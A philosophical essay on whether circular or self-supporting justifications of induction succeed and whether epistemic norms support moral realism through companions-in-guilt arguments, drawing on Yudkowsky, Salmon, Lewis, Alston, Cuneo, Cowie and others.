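Yudkowsky raises a serious difficulty for himself. If someone generated minds at random and let each revise its beliefs until they were coherent, most of those minds would presumably still be wrong, so coherence can't be what makes our own beliefs trustworthy. He answers that our brains were not generated at random but shaped by natural selection, which would quickly have eliminated creatures with anti-Occamian or anti-Laplacian priors, such as an animal that grew more confident of a water hole each time it found the place dry.

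This explains how we could have come to reason well, but Yudkowsky notes that the same history also gives specific grounds for doubt, because our ancestors needed brains for the savanna and not for mathematics. Biologists could also have found that survival in our ancestors' circumstances depended on expecting patterns to reverse, which would have given us a reason to distrust our expectations. Whether such a history undermines moral beliefs is a separate dispute.

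Natural selection gives people who already use induction a good explanation of why it has worked, but it can't show anyone else that induction will keep working. Selection acted only on past events, so a brain suited to a world whose patterns end tomorrow would have survived as well until now as one suited to a world whose patterns continue. Biologists also relied on induction to discover evolution from fossils, living species and experiments. A counter-inductive mind could accept the whole history and conclude that human brains have worked for so long that they are about to stop working.

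### A machine that rewrites its own reasoning

In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky explained that his view came from trying to work out how to build an AI that improves its own source code. Such a machine might consider replacing the part of its program that performs induction. To decide, it would use the existing part to estimate how well the old and new versions would forecast. Yudkowsky thought the machine should reason about its own transistors as it would about any others, with no special rule for questions about itself. He wrote that people who wouldn't want the machine to delete its induction shouldn't hold that induction is unjustifiable.

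That is a fair challenge to someone who calls induction unjustified but would still be alarmed to see the machine delete it. It doesn't help us choose between priors, though, because a counter-inductive machine reviewing its own code would estimate that the counter-inductive part will forecast better and would keep it, and its builders would approve if they were counter-inductive too.

Yudkowsky also separated two questions that people tend to confuse. The first, "Does induction work?", is about what probability to give to the next forecast coming true, and he thinks a machine may answer it by induction. The second, "Why does induction work?", is about why the universe is regular, which he regarded as still mysterious. Answering the second question with "because induction works" is circular, and answering it with "because I believe that it works" is magical thinking. A reader proposed a third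 question, whether anyone can *prove* that induction works, and pointed out that the answer could be no even if induction does work.

He wrote that the goal is "to win", which for beliefs means getting as close to the truth as possible. Consistency is only a by-product. Five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will a map drawn from fantasy and four copies of it. He thought his loops differed from ordinary circular logic because they include a judgement about one's own reasoning, but he admitted that he hadn't yet worked out the exact difference. A commenter asked whether philosophers' distinction between premise-circular and rule-circular arguments would explain it.

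### Black's defence and Salmon's reply

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises, openly or in disguise. The sheet of paper is an example. A rule-circular argument supports a rule of inference by using that rule, without listing the rule's reliability as a premise. In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black defended induction with an argument of this second kind. His rule, slightly simplified, was to infer from "most examined As have been B" that the next A will probably be B. He applied it to its own uses:

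- In most examined cases, using this rule on true premises has led to a true conclusion.
- So the next use of the rule on true premises will probably lead to a true conclusion.

The premise is only about the past, so a person could know it and still doubt the conclusion. For this reason, Black denied that the argument begged the question. Also, if the rule had usually failed, the same reasoning would have led to the opposite conclusion, that it would probably fail next time.

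Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, replied that a counter-inductive rule can get the same kind of support. Under one such rule, if most examined As have *not* been B, the next A will probably be B. Most uses of this rule have not been successful, so the rule implies that its next use probably will be. Yudkowsky tells this as a joke in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. When someone asks beings with anti-Laplacian priors why they keep using what never works, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

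Deduction has the same problem. The British philosopher Susan Haack showed this in *The Justification of Deduction* (1976) with an invalid rule she called "modus morons", which goes from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Suppose "if A, then B" and "B" are both true. If A is also true, then B is true. B is true, so by modus morons, A is true, and the rule has led from truths to a truth. A person who uses the rule will find nothing wrong with this argument.

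*When circular reasoning is logical evidence*, a post on LessWrong, calls such replies parody arguments. It describes a universce in which time is a two-hour loop, and a blue goo whose tiny parts live for at least an hour and a half and duplicate themselves every hour. If the goo fills space at one moment, it still fills space an hour later, and so on around the loop, which seems to show that the universe is full of goo. But if there is no goo at one moment, there will be none an hour later, and the same reasoning shows that the universe is empty. According to the post, circular arguments generally fail to explain anything because they can be inverted in this way.

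The commenter's suggestion therefore distinguishes Yudkowsky's loop from the sheet of paper as he described it, but not good loops from bad ones, because anyone can turn a premise into a rule. The owner of the sheet could drop the line "everything on this sheet is true" and adopt the rule of believing whatever the sheet contains. If the sheet contains the words "this rule is reliable", the argument becomes rule-circular, but we still learn nothing about helium.

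### Whether counter-induction can survive success

Salmon's parody isn't perfectly symmetrical with induction. A commenter under *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* noticed that a mind that trusts whatever has never worked can keep doing so only as long as it keeps failing. The commenter imagined a gambler called Jim who reasons this way and plays on a roulette wheel rigged so that every number he bets on comes up. His way of choosing numbers has worked, so by his own principle it should now be less likely to work. The commenter asked whether so much success would eventually make Jim reject his prior.

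It wouldn't. After a few wins Jim expects to lose, and the next win proves him wrong. If he forecasts his wins by the reversed form of Laplace's rule, after ten wins in a row he gives an eleventh win a probability of 1/12. The wheel makes his bets succeed but his forecasts fail, and under his principle a forecast's failures are a reason to trust it.

Counter-induction can give conflicting forecasts once its forecasts have succeeded. Suppose that balls drawn from an urn alternate red, white, red, white, red. A simple counter-inductive rule is to expect whichever colour has come up less often, and to make no forecast when they are level. The rule forecast white after the first ball and again after the third, and was right both times. After the fifth ball it forecasts white again. But a mind that is also counter-inductive about its own record will expect a rule that has been right both times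 to fail, so it should expect red and can't also follow the rule.

A simple inductive rule also leads to conflict here. Someone who expects the more common colour would have forecast red after the first and third balls and been wrong both times. The balls so far now lead them to forecast red again, but their record leads them to expect that forecast to be wrong. If they go by their record, they will expect white, which is correct, and they may go on to notice the alternation. If the counter-inductive mind goes by what it infers from its own record, it will expect red and be wrong.

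| How a mind reasons about balls and about its own record | After mostly correct forecasts | After mostly incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inductively | Keeps its rule | Has reason to change its rule |
| Counter-inductively | Has reason to change its rule | Keeps its rule |

Salmon's two loops respond to evidence in opposite ways. People who use induction get a warning when their forecasts have been going wrong, while people who use counter-induction get one when theirs have been going right. Most of us would call the second arrangement absurd and take a counter-inductive mind's approval of its own method as a sign that the method is bad.

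But this mind lives in a world where the sun keeps rising, so its forecasts have failed and no conflict has arisen. It can understand that it would have to distrust its rule after enough successes, but that gives it no reason to distrust the rule now, just as a patient has no reason to refuse a medicine because she will stop taking it once it has worked. If the rule has failed 1,000 times and never succeeded, the mind can expect 1,000 successes before the two totals are equal. If we object that it approves of its rule only when the rule has a bad record, it will agree and say that a bad record is encouraging. The objection can persuade only someone who already thinks that past failures make future failures more likely.

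A mind that is counter-inductive about sunrises but judges forecasting methods by their past success would have a reason to change. It would notice that its method has failed every morning and drop it, much as Schurz's meta-inductivist would. Salmon's objection works only for a mind that is counter-inductive about methods too.

### Lewis on methods that rate themselves

The American philosopher David Lewis studied this kind of self-assessment in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). A person can use an inductive method to estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including that one. Lewis called a method immodest if its user would estimate that it is at least as accurate as any rival. He thought adopting any other kind would be unreasonable. Similarly, nobody could completely trust a consumer magazine that rated a competing magazine as the better buy and itself as unacceptable, because trusting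 it would mean following its advice to trust the competitor.

Lewis applied the test to a family of methods that Carnap had described. With two colours, after r reds in n draws, they give the next red a probability of:

(r + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The number λ determines how slowly the user learns. Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule, and a huge λ keeps the probability near 1/2 whatever happens. Lewis found that, under certain assumptions, exactly one method in the family is immodest, so requiring immodesty would determine λ. Sometimes that method has λ = 0, and a person who used it would be certain after a single red ball that the next one will be red. Lewis thought it unreasonable to adopt such a method and suggested reconsidering his assumptions, including his measure of accuracy.

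With another common measure, immodesty excludes no coherent prior. This measure defines the loss as the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting red as 1 and white as 0. After four reds and one white, a mind using the reversed rule gives red a probability of 2/7. It expects its own forecast to lose 2/7 × (5/7)² + 5/7 × (2/7)² = 10/49, or about 0.20, and Laplace's forecast of 5/7 to lose 2/7 × (2/7)² + 5/7 × (5/7)² = 133/343, or about 0.39. A mind using Laplace's rule expects a loss of about 0.20 from its own forecast and about 0.39 from the reversed rule's.

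A coherent mind with the reversed prior therefore rates itself highest whether its forecasts have succeeded or failed. It avoids the conflict over the alternating balls because it has no separate opinion about its record. Its probability that white comes next is also its probability that a forecast of white will be right. *Reflective Bayesianism*, another LessWrong post, accepts that someone who has fully worked out a probability distribution shouldn't think a different one is better. It also describes the reaction of readers who find it crazy to think one's beliefs are the best only because they are one's own. Immodesty can reveal that a mind's opinions conflict, but a coherent, immodest mind can still expect darkness every morning.

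### Alston on being justified without a neutral proof

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), the philosopher William Alston asked what such arguments could still achieve. He considered a track-record argument for sense perception. On Monday I seemed to see a cup, and there was a cup. On Tuesday I seemed to see a dog, and there was a dog. After many such cases, I conclude that perception is reliable. No premise states that perception is reliable, but I know there was a cup only because I looked. Alston called an argument for the reliability of a source of belief epistemically circular when we have to rely on that source to be justified in believing the premises.

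He thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion. If perception is reliable, my belief about the cup may be justified even though I have never shown that it is. I can then collect many justified beliefs and draw the conclusion from them. The philosopher James Van Cleve defended induction along these lines in 1984, arguing that if induction is reliable, people can use it to learn that it is.

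The argument is weak because it is conditional. Alston acknowledged that it can't tell us which sources are reliable, because the users of an unreliable source can produce an argument of the same form. A fortune teller, for example, can check her crystal ball's past answers by consulting the crystal ball, and the ball will appear reliable. In *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification*, Sosna (2021) similarly finds that epistemically circular arguments become indiscriminate if it is too easy to be justified in believing their premises. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), Alston looked for a non-circular argument for the reliability of perception and found none that succeeded. He argued instead that it is reasonable in practice to keep using well-established ways of forming beliefs, as long as nothing we learn counts strongly enough against them.

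On Alston's account, if nature is regular, people who use induction are justified in expecting the sun to rise and a counter-inductive mind's confidence is misplaced, even if neither can prove this to the other. This fits Yudkowsky's view that justification doesn't depend on persuading every possible mind. But it also means that each side can claim only that it is justified if its own method is reliable.

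### Demski's defence of circular reasoning

Yudkowsky left the difference between good and bad loops to common sense. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, thinks Yudkowsky never found a structural difference. In *Circular Reasoning* (2024), Demski points out that Yudkowsky's case against the Bible is against particular claims in it. He also finds two pieces of advice in Yudkowsky's essay that conflict. The first is to use everything one knows on every question, which gives loops no special role. The second allows loops only if they pass through a general account of how one's reasoning works, which gives beliefs about reasoning a special status as foundations.

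Demski himself defends circular arguments more openly. "A, therefore A" is logically valid, so any flaw in it must be something other than invalidity. A circular argument usually fails to persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion, but the person giving it may only be explaining what they believe. If Bob says that he believes in God because of the Bible, and in the Bible because God inspired it, Demski thinks that Alice should question those claims rather than the circularity. But Bob can't count the same evidence twice by becoming surer of God because of the Bible, then surer of the Bible because of God, and so on until he is certain.

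He argues that a valid loop is slight evidence for the beliefs in it, because it could have failed. For example, if the Bible claimed that an evil and deceptive God had written it, anyone who believed it would have a reason to stop. Suppose a false set of beliefs has a 1 in 5 chance of undermining itself like this and a true set never does. Someone who gives a set of beliefs a 50 per cent chance of being true and finds no such conflict should raise that to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56 per cent.

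If counter-induction has worked in the past, it implies that it will fail in the future, so anyone who trusts it has a reason not to, as with the book by the deceptive God. If it has failed in the past, it passes the test, as does induction if it has worked. In our world induction has worked and counter-induction has failed, so both get the same small bonus, which doesn't help us choose between them. Demski accepts that coherence rules out some sets of beliefs but doesn't pick out a single correct one.

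A commenter in the *Circular reasoning* discussion on LessWrong went further, arguing that people can construct a simple circular argument for any conclusion, and that because these arguments all have the same form, they must all provide the same support, namely none. This is right about the sheet of paper, whose owner can write any number on it, but less convincing about longer loops, which can break, as the deceptive God example shows. Another reader observed that a circular argument is usually weak evidence *against* its conclusion, because people defending a truth can normally find a better argument. That is sensible advice about helium but less useful about induction, since nobody should expect a non-circular argument for induction even if it works perfectly.

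*All knowledge is circularly justified*, also on LessWrong, recommends comparing circular justification with the alternatives. It looks attractive if the only other option is to reach a level with no justification at all. But a counter-inductive mind also has a circular justification, so the comparison gives us no reason to prefer ours.

### A limit on self-trust

Yudkowsky described a mathematical limit on loops of this kind in *You Provably Can't Trust Yourself* (2008). It comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 about formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. The theorem applies to any system T that includes ordinary arithmetic, and to any statement C. If T proves "if T proves C, then C is true", then T also proves C.

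Suppose that T's designers want it to trust all its own proofs, so they let it prove this conditional for every statement, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that 0 = 1, and from that it can prove anything. As Yudkowsky put it, "As soon as you start trusting yourself, you become unworthy of trust." The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives Kurt Gödel's closely related result that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency.

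A formal system can safely include the assumption that a different, weaker system is trustworthy. Yudkowsky considers Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a second system that adds the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. The second system can prove more than the first, but it doesn't include the same assumption about its own proofs. A third system can add that assumption about the second, and so on. People who seek a formal proof that their proofs are trustworthy therefore get an endless chain of systems that never loops back on itself.

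The limit applies to complete trust in one's own proofs. Yudkowsky's loop in July was weaker, since he claimed only that induction has usually worked and will probably keep working. The theorem doesn't prevent a mind from being fairly confident in its own reasoning. In 2016 researchers described an idealized reasoner called a logical inductor, which gives mathematical statements probabilities as if they were prices in a market. It learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without having to prove that those future beliefs will all be true.

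Yudkowsky concluded that people should trust a thought because a trustworthy rule produced it, and never merely because they think it. A counter-inductive mind can fully agree. It can also prove Löb's theorem, avoid claiming that all its own proofs are sound, and name the rule behind each of its forecasts. But it will say that the rule is trustworthy because it has failed every time so far.

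## If epistemic norms survive, do moral norms?

No argument will move a mind that trusts its rule because the rule has always failed, but few people would infer that there is no fact about whether the sun will rise. Hallquist thinks the same reasoning applies to morality. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*, he says he was once disturbed by the thought that some creationists might go on believing in a young earth whatever evidence they saw and however long they lived. He doesn't know whether any actual person is like that, but some possible minds certainly are. This no longer bothers him, because the earth is about 4.5 billion years old whether they accept it or not. He concludes that anyone who agrees shouldn't deny that there are objective moral truths just because moral arguments would fail to move some possible minds.

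Hallquist rejects the inference from "some possible mind would never accept this" to "there is no fact of the matter". Some possible mind would never accept the age of the earth, yet the earth's age is a fact, so the inference is invalid on any subject. But astrologers could use the same defence, because astrology isn't shown to be false, though it is, by the possibility of a mind that rejects every horoscope. Hallquist's argument therefore removes one objection to moral facts without providing any evidence for them, whereas geologists have evidence from radioactive decay in rocks and meteorites that the earth is old.

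Hallquist's readers tested the comparison between epistemic and moral norms on Clippy, an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips. One said that Clippy knows what is moral and doesn't care. Another asked how this differed from a creationist who knows what scientists believe and doesn't care, and a third replied that the creationist is mistaken about the origin of the earth. Clippy might correctly predict every moral judgement people make. It would still be missing something if there are moral facts beyond those judgements, but Hallquist's argument doesn't settle whether there are.

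Some philosophers have tried to use the comparison to defend moral facts. Their companions-in-guilt argument is that the case against moral facts would also rule out something we can't give up, such as facts about what we ought to believe.

### Why error theorists reject moral reasons

Moral error theorists hold that people who make moral judgements are trying to state facts, and that no such facts exist. On their view, someone who says "torture is wrong" makes much the same kind of mistake as someone who reads a person's future in the stars. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the best-known defence of this position in 1977.

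Christopher Cowie's *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* (2015) introduces moral error theory with a person who watches a stranger do something gratuitously cruel. She judges that he ought to stop, and she takes this to mean that he has a reason to stop even if he is enjoying himself and local custom permits it. Such a reason is categorical, because it applies to him whatever he wants. The rules of chess also give people reasons, but only players need to care about them, whereas the stranger can't opt out of the moral judgement.

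Error theorists add that there are no categorical reasons. Some argue that a reason can exist only where a desire or a convention explains it, and Richard Garner found it hard to make sense of "a demand without a demander". Others, such as Bart Streumer, object that moral reasons would have to be irreducibly normative, meaning that no description in non-normative terms could capture them. If either objection is right, the reason that the onlooker attributes to the stranger does not exist, and her judgement is mistaken.

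But the same seems to be true of evidence. Cowie imagines a traveller who reads on the departure board that the train leaves at 8:25. The board gives her a reason to believe this, whether or not she wants to. If categorical reasons are impossible, neither the board nor any other evidence gives anyone such a reason.

### Cuneo's core argument

The American philosopher Terence Cuneo built a book on this thought, *The Normative Web* (2007). James Lenman sets out its central argument in his *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on *The Normative Web*:

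1. If there are no moral facts, there are no epistemic facts.
2. There are epistemic facts.
3. So there are moral facts.
4. If there are moral facts, moral realism is true.
5. So moral realism is true.

In this argument, an epistemic fact is a fact about how well someone believes something. For example, it is an epistemic fact that a geologist is justified in believing the earth is old, whereas the earth's being old is a fact of geology. The third step follows logically from the first two. Cuneo defends the fourth only briefly in the book. He said in an interview with 3:16 AM that he means facts "as realists understand them", which makes the fourth premise nearly trivial, so it needs little defence, but makes the second harder to establish. An opponent can agree that some beliefs are better justified than others and still deny that this is a fact of the kind realists have in mind.

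The first premise depends on the parity premise, the claim that epistemic norms share whatever feature people object to in moral norms. Cuneo considers six such features.

| Complaint about moral facts | Epistemic counterpart |
|---|---|
| Two acts can't differ in wrongness without differing in some ordinary respect | Two beliefs can't differ in justification without some ordinary difference, for example in the evidence |
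| Moral reasons motivate by themselves | So do reasons for belief |
| They apply whatever the agent wants | Evidence applies whatever the believer hopes |
| They don't fit a scientific picture of nature | Neither does justification |
| They explain few other facts, or none | Neither does justification |
| People disagree about them deeply and persistently | People also disagree about what it is reasonable to believe |

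The second and sixth rows are the least convincing. People don't choose what to believe, so it sounds odd to say that reasons motivate their beliefs. Cuneo answers that moral reasons can also bear on beliefs, and epistemic reasons on intentions. As for disagreement, he points out that moral disputes are bound up with disputes over human nature and the credibility of religions, so it would be surprising if all the deep disagreement were moral.

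Even if all six comparisons hold, they support only a conditional. In the 2018 survey *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, Cowie points out that a stubborn error theorist can accept this conditional and conclude that there are no epistemic facts either. If the argument works, something must be wrong with the case against categorical reasons, but the argument doesn't identify the mistake.

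### Reducing reasons for belief to probability

One way to deny the parity premise is to say that epistemic facts are only facts about probability, as Chris Heathwood does in *Moral and Epistemic Open-Question Arguments* (2009). The title refers to an argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore. A person can be sure that an act causes pleasure and still sensibly ask whether it is good, so Moore concluded that being good is not the same thing as causing pleasure. Heathwood finds this argument convincing about morality but not about evidence. He thinks that someone who grants that the wet streets are evidence that it rained cannot sensibly ask whether they are a reason to believe that it rained.

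He can therefore identify "it is reasonable for her to believe that it rained" with "it is likely that it rained, given her background information". Lenman similarly suggests that smoke is a reason to believe in fire because P(fire | smoke) is greater than P(fire), which is due to the physical connection between fire and smoke. Such reasons are categorical in a harmless way, because how likely smoke makes fire doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If nothing comparable is available for moral reasons, an error theorist can accept epistemic reasons and reject moral ones.

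Critics reply that filling in the details brings norms back. Cowie's survey gives three places where this might happen. The first is how likely rain has to be. If the answer is "likely enough to make the belief permissible", the definition contains what it was meant to replace. The second is a person's background information, which raises the same worry if it consists of what she knows or justifiably believes. The third is probability itself, which some philosophers explain as the confidence a reasonable person would have.

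The third problem is the most serious, because whether evidence raises or lowers a probability depends on the prior. When a ball drawn from an urn is red, a mind that uses Laplace's rule raises its probability that the next ball will be red, while a mind that uses the reversed rule lowers it.

If support is relative to each mind's own prior, it is purely descriptive, but then the counter-inductive mind has as good a reason to expect white as we have to expect red. If support is relative to the correct prior, the counter-inductive mind is making a mistake, but then we have to explain what makes a prior correct, and "it is the one a reasonable mind would have" appeals to a norm again. Cowie allows for a more objective kind of support, measured against a set of true propositions, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since the two minds can agree about every draw so far and still disagree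 about the next one.

In reply to the worry about probability, Heathwood prefers to say that it is reasonable to become more confident of rain when we see wet streets because they make rain more likely, not the other way round. Most people would agree. But even if probability explains reasonableness, that doesn't settle which of two coherent priors gives the probability that matters.

### Reasons like those of chess

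Another way to deny parity is to accept that epistemic norms are norms but deny that they have categorical force. David Papineau compares them to chess. A player may be correctly told that she ought to move her queen, but the advice has no authority over anyone who doesn't want to win. Cowie developed this idea in a 2020 book, which Cuneo and Case reviewed in *Morality and Epistemic Judgement*. Cowie calls reasons of this sort institutional. Etiquette and law supply them too. In a country with unjust laws, a person may have a legal reason to do something dreadful but no genuine reason to do it.

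Lenman uses a story to show how the same facts could matter to some minds and not to others. Intelligent cows find a book about catching fish. They admire its accuracy but have no use for it, since they eat grass. Intelligent seals find the book and use it to decide what to do. The cows and the seals agree on every fact in it. Lenman thinks that facts about evidence guide us as the book guides the seals, because we care about getting things right, and that we use "ought" to endorse that aim. This leaves open how much of the force of epistemic norms comes from such interests.

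In *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, Cowie uses trivial truths to support the institutional view. Suppose a man has good evidence for the claim that the number of letters on a cereal packet is even, but he doesn't care whether it is, and knowing would serve none of his purposes. The evidence counts in favour of the claim being *true*. Cowie asks why it should also count in favour of the man *believing* it. On the institutional view, it does so only if he has a reason to take part in forming true beliefs about cereal packets, and he has no such reason. Cowie admits that he has no conclusive argument here and that the example is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees.

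Cuneo and Case agree that there is typically no genuine reason to believe trivial truths, but they draw a different conclusion. They hold that a genuine epistemic reason depends on whether a belief would help someone achieve something like understanding or wisdom, or avoid something like ignorance, and not simply on the strength of the evidence. This answers the example but weakens their own position, because the further they separate genuine reasons from evidence, the easier it becomes for an error theorist to accept all the evidence and deny that genuine reasons exist.

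A more direct defence of parity uses the error theorists' own arguments. Error theorists have to show that moral reasons don't depend on an end or standard that a person might not share, since otherwise moral judgements could be true in the way that advice about chess is true. If their case rests on how people talk about cruelty, a defender can point out that people talk about evidence in the same way. When a man ignores the evidence, nobody withdraws their criticism on learning that he prefers to ignore it. In an example from Cuneo, which Lenman retells, a man has resolved always to believe the worst of a neighbour, but he sees her rescue children from a fire and can't help believing that she is brave. He is justified in believing this even though it defeats his goal.

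In *Moral and Epistemic Error Theory* (2018), Jonas Olson argues that error theorists can plausibly reject the parity premise. He also thinks they can reject the conclusion people usually draw from it, that without irreducibly normative reasons there would be neither moral nor epistemic reasons.

### The indifferent judge

Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, tries to show that anyone who has evidence for a claim has a reason to believe it. He starts from Moore's observation that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd, though it could easily be true. Campbell's version is "I have evidence that p, but I have no reason to believe it".

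In Campbell's example, a walker called Abe finds a paw print in a forest and recognizes it as evidence that a tiger is near, but says she has no reason to believe there is a tiger because the question doesn't interest her. If the institutional view is right, what she says could be true. Campbell doubts that her words describe a possible situation, and if they don't, the evidence gives her a reason whatever she cares about. He applies this to trivial truths as well, so a child who is bored by arithmetic still has a reason to believe that 2 + 2 = 4. We may choose whether to look into a question, just as we may choose whether to make a promise, but lack of interest doesn't release us once we have the evidence or have made the promise.

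He also attacks the comparison with games. People could change the rules of chess to allow castling through check, and they would still be playing a game. If belief were like chess, some other state would have to represent the world while giving evidence no role. Campbell thinks no such state is possible, because what a thought is about depends partly on what the thinker would accept as bearing on it. He asks whether large plant-eating cats on a planet of Alpha Centauri would count as tigers. When Abe says that all tigers eat meat, there may be nothing in her head that settles this, so the answer depends on standards she shares with other speakers, and a creature that recognized no such standards would have no thoughts about tigers.

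The absurdity of Abe's remark has a simpler explanation, however. If "a reason to believe" just means "evidence", as Heathwood holds, Abe has contradicted herself, like someone who says that a man is a bachelor and married. Nothing follows about whether there are categorical reasons of the sort that error theorists deny. Campbell argues that no such reduction is possible, but his argument requires him to reject what he calls metaphysical realism, the view that the world settles which thoughts are true independently of the thinkers' attitudes. That is a large concession for a defender of objective morality to make, and Cuneo, by Campbell's account, accepts metaphysical realism.

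Even if Campbell is right, his norm is very permissive. A counter-inductive mind treats each sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise the next day, and believes accordingly. It agrees that evidence gives reasons for belief and disagrees with us only about what is evidence for what.

### Giving up epistemic facts as well

Cuneo's second premise is that epistemic facts exist, which some error theorists deny. Streumer's *Unbelievable Errors* (2017) extends the error theory to all normative judgements. Olson accepted an epistemic error theory in a 2014 book and later argued that parity can be resisted.

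Cuneo thinks this position undercuts itself. If we have an epistemic reason to believe it, it is false, because it implies there are no such reasons. If we don't, we have no reason to believe it or anything else. He adds that if it were true, no belief would be more justified than any other, and there could be no arguments, because the premises of an argument are meant to be evidence for its conclusion.

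The error theorists reply that a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it. They also distinguish evidence from reasons, and hold that there may be decisive evidence for the epistemic error theory even though nobody is categorically required to respond to it. Arguments would still be possible too, since they need only evidence. Rach Cosker-Rowland has objected that knowledge requires justification, so nobody would know anything in a world without it. *Good News for Moral Error Theorists* answers on the error theorists' behalf that "justification" can mean either having evidence or having a categorical reason. People would still have evidence for their beliefs, so they could still have knowledge.

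These replies defeat the charge of outright self-contradiction, but they depend heavily on the idea that evidence involves no norms, so the difficulty about priors returns. An epistemic error theorist can say that past sunrises support another sunrise relative to our prior and darkness relative to the counter-inductive prior, but she can't say that anyone ought to prefer our prior. De Canson reached a similar conclusion about the unobserved by a different argument and called it inductive scepticism.

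Belief itself causes more trouble for the error theory. Some philosophers think that a state is a belief partly because it is subject to a norm of truth, as a move in chess is subject to the rules. If so, a world without norms contains no beliefs, including beliefs in the error theory. Cowie's survey lists three replies. Error theorists can deny that belief is normative in this way, try to reduce the norm to something descriptive, or accept that nobody believes anything. If they accept that, they would have to explain how people think and act without beliefs.

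Streumer responds, unusually, by arguing that nobody, including himself, can fully believe his theory, and he counts this in its favour. He reasons that there can't be a reason for people to believe what they are unable to believe, so the lack of a reason to believe the theory is no objection to it. This response is consistent, but not encouraging.

How much all this counts against the error theorist depends on what a person already believes. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) concludes that recent objections will do little to move people who already doubt that anything is categorically normative. This is probably right, since someone who has already denied that torture is wrong gives up little more by denying that the traveller ought to believe the departure board. For everyone else, having to deny this is still a reason to reject error theory, and that reason is no weaker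 because people who already doubt categorical norms are willing to accept the denial.

### Cowie's master argument

Cowie thinks that Cuneo's support for one of his two main premises undermines the other. *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work* (Cowie 2014) gave the first version of this objection. Cuneo defends the existence of epistemic reasons by arguing that denying them is self-defeating. Denying moral reasons isn't self-defeating in this way, so this defence doesn't extend to them. Cowie compares an argument associated with W. V. O. Quine and Hilary Putnam, that we should believe in numbers because science can't do without them. People who accept this argument believe in the mathematical objects that science needs, but they don't conclude that every abstract object exists.

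According to Wittwer's *Moral Error Theory, Explanatory Dispensability and the Limits of Guilt*, Cosker-Rowland and Ramon Das replied that Cowie had asked too much of the parity premise. The premise is that moral and epistemic reasons share the feature to which error theorists object, not that we have the same grounds for believing in both. Suppose a zoologist claims that no mammals lay eggs because no mammal could. Even an unusual mammal like the platypus refutes her, but it doesn't show that bats lay eggs. Similarly, an epistemic reason would refute the claim that categorical reasons are impossible, but it wouldn't show that there are any moral ones.

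Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, tries to narrow that gap by arguing that moral and epistemic reasons are instances of one relation. The word "reason" doesn't have two unrelated meanings, as "bank" does in "river bank" and "savings bank". A single use can cover both kinds, as in "that she is drowning is a reason to believe that she needs help and to help her". If there is only one relation, and epistemic reasons show that it exists, then accepting moral reasons adds more things of a familiar kind, not a new kind of thing. The only remaining objection is that it is tidier to accept fewer reasons. Cosker-Rowland thinks the drawback of declaring so much ordinary thought mistaken easily outweighs that advantage.

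For example, a father might return from a remote island and find that his small daughter correctly answers every question he asks about it, though he knows that nothing could explain how. He should still be sceptical of fortune tellers, but he can no longer assume that she will get the next question about the island wrong just because nothing could explain her getting it right.

The grammar is weak support for a single relation, since it shows at most that people speak as if there were one. The conclusion is also limited, because it only removes strangeness as an objection to moral reasons. The positive case for them is still that we already believe in them, much as it was after Hallquist's argument.

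Cowie's later version, which he calls the master argument, is a dilemma:

1. Nobody can establish, against an error theorist, that there are categorical reasons for belief unless those reasons are the same thing as evidential support.
2. If they are not the same thing, the error theorist will accept the evidence and deny the reasons, so the second premise of the companions-in-guilt argument is left without support.
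3. If they are the same thing, reasons for belief reduce to facts about probability. They then lack the feature that makes moral reasons suspect, so the parity premise is false.

Cowie concludes that the argument fails either way. But the second step concerns what an error theorist can be made to accept, and a premise can be true and well supported even if a determined opponent rejects it. In his own survey, Cowie grants that a companions-in-guilt argument could be sound without persuading error theorists, though he thinks it would lose much of its appeal.

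The third step also has a gap. If reasons for belief are the same thing as evidential support, then either both are descriptive or both are normative. Cowie needs both to be descriptive, and he relies on Heathwood's view of wet streets and rain to support this. That isn't enough, because the two minds drawing balls from the urn agree only on how to describe the draws and disagree about what the draws support.

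Defenders of the strategy also ask why categorical reasons for action can't reduce to something ordinary if categorical reasons for belief can. Cowie offers three explanations. Action requires a desire and belief doesn't, so anyone who thinks that a reason must be able to motivate will find desire-independent reasons more puzzling for action. Belief may also aim at truth, while action has no aim from which moral reasons could follow. Finally, people may disagree too much about what moral words involve for any reduction to succeed. Each explanation might be correct, but Cowie admits that the second needs a lot more work, and all three are contested claims about morality or the mind. Error theorists can't use the master argument to avoid those disputes. Cowie's reasons support the claim that the companions-in-guilt argument isn't obviously sound. Cuneo and Case notice that his book sometimes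 makes only this claim and sometimes the stronger one that the argument is unsound.

Cuneo also argues for moral facts in a way that doesn't depend on an analogy. He holds that some facts are both moral and epistemic. A possible example is a juror who convicts a defendant without weighing the evidence, and who seems to wrong the defendant by believing badly. If we need such facts to theorize at all, we are already committed to some moral facts. Winokur (2017), in *Ontological Entanglement in the Normative Web*, finds the appeal to these mixed facts problematic. An error theorist can try to divide the juror's failure into a careless belief and a wrong done to the defendant, and accept only the first.

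### Error theories with other grounds

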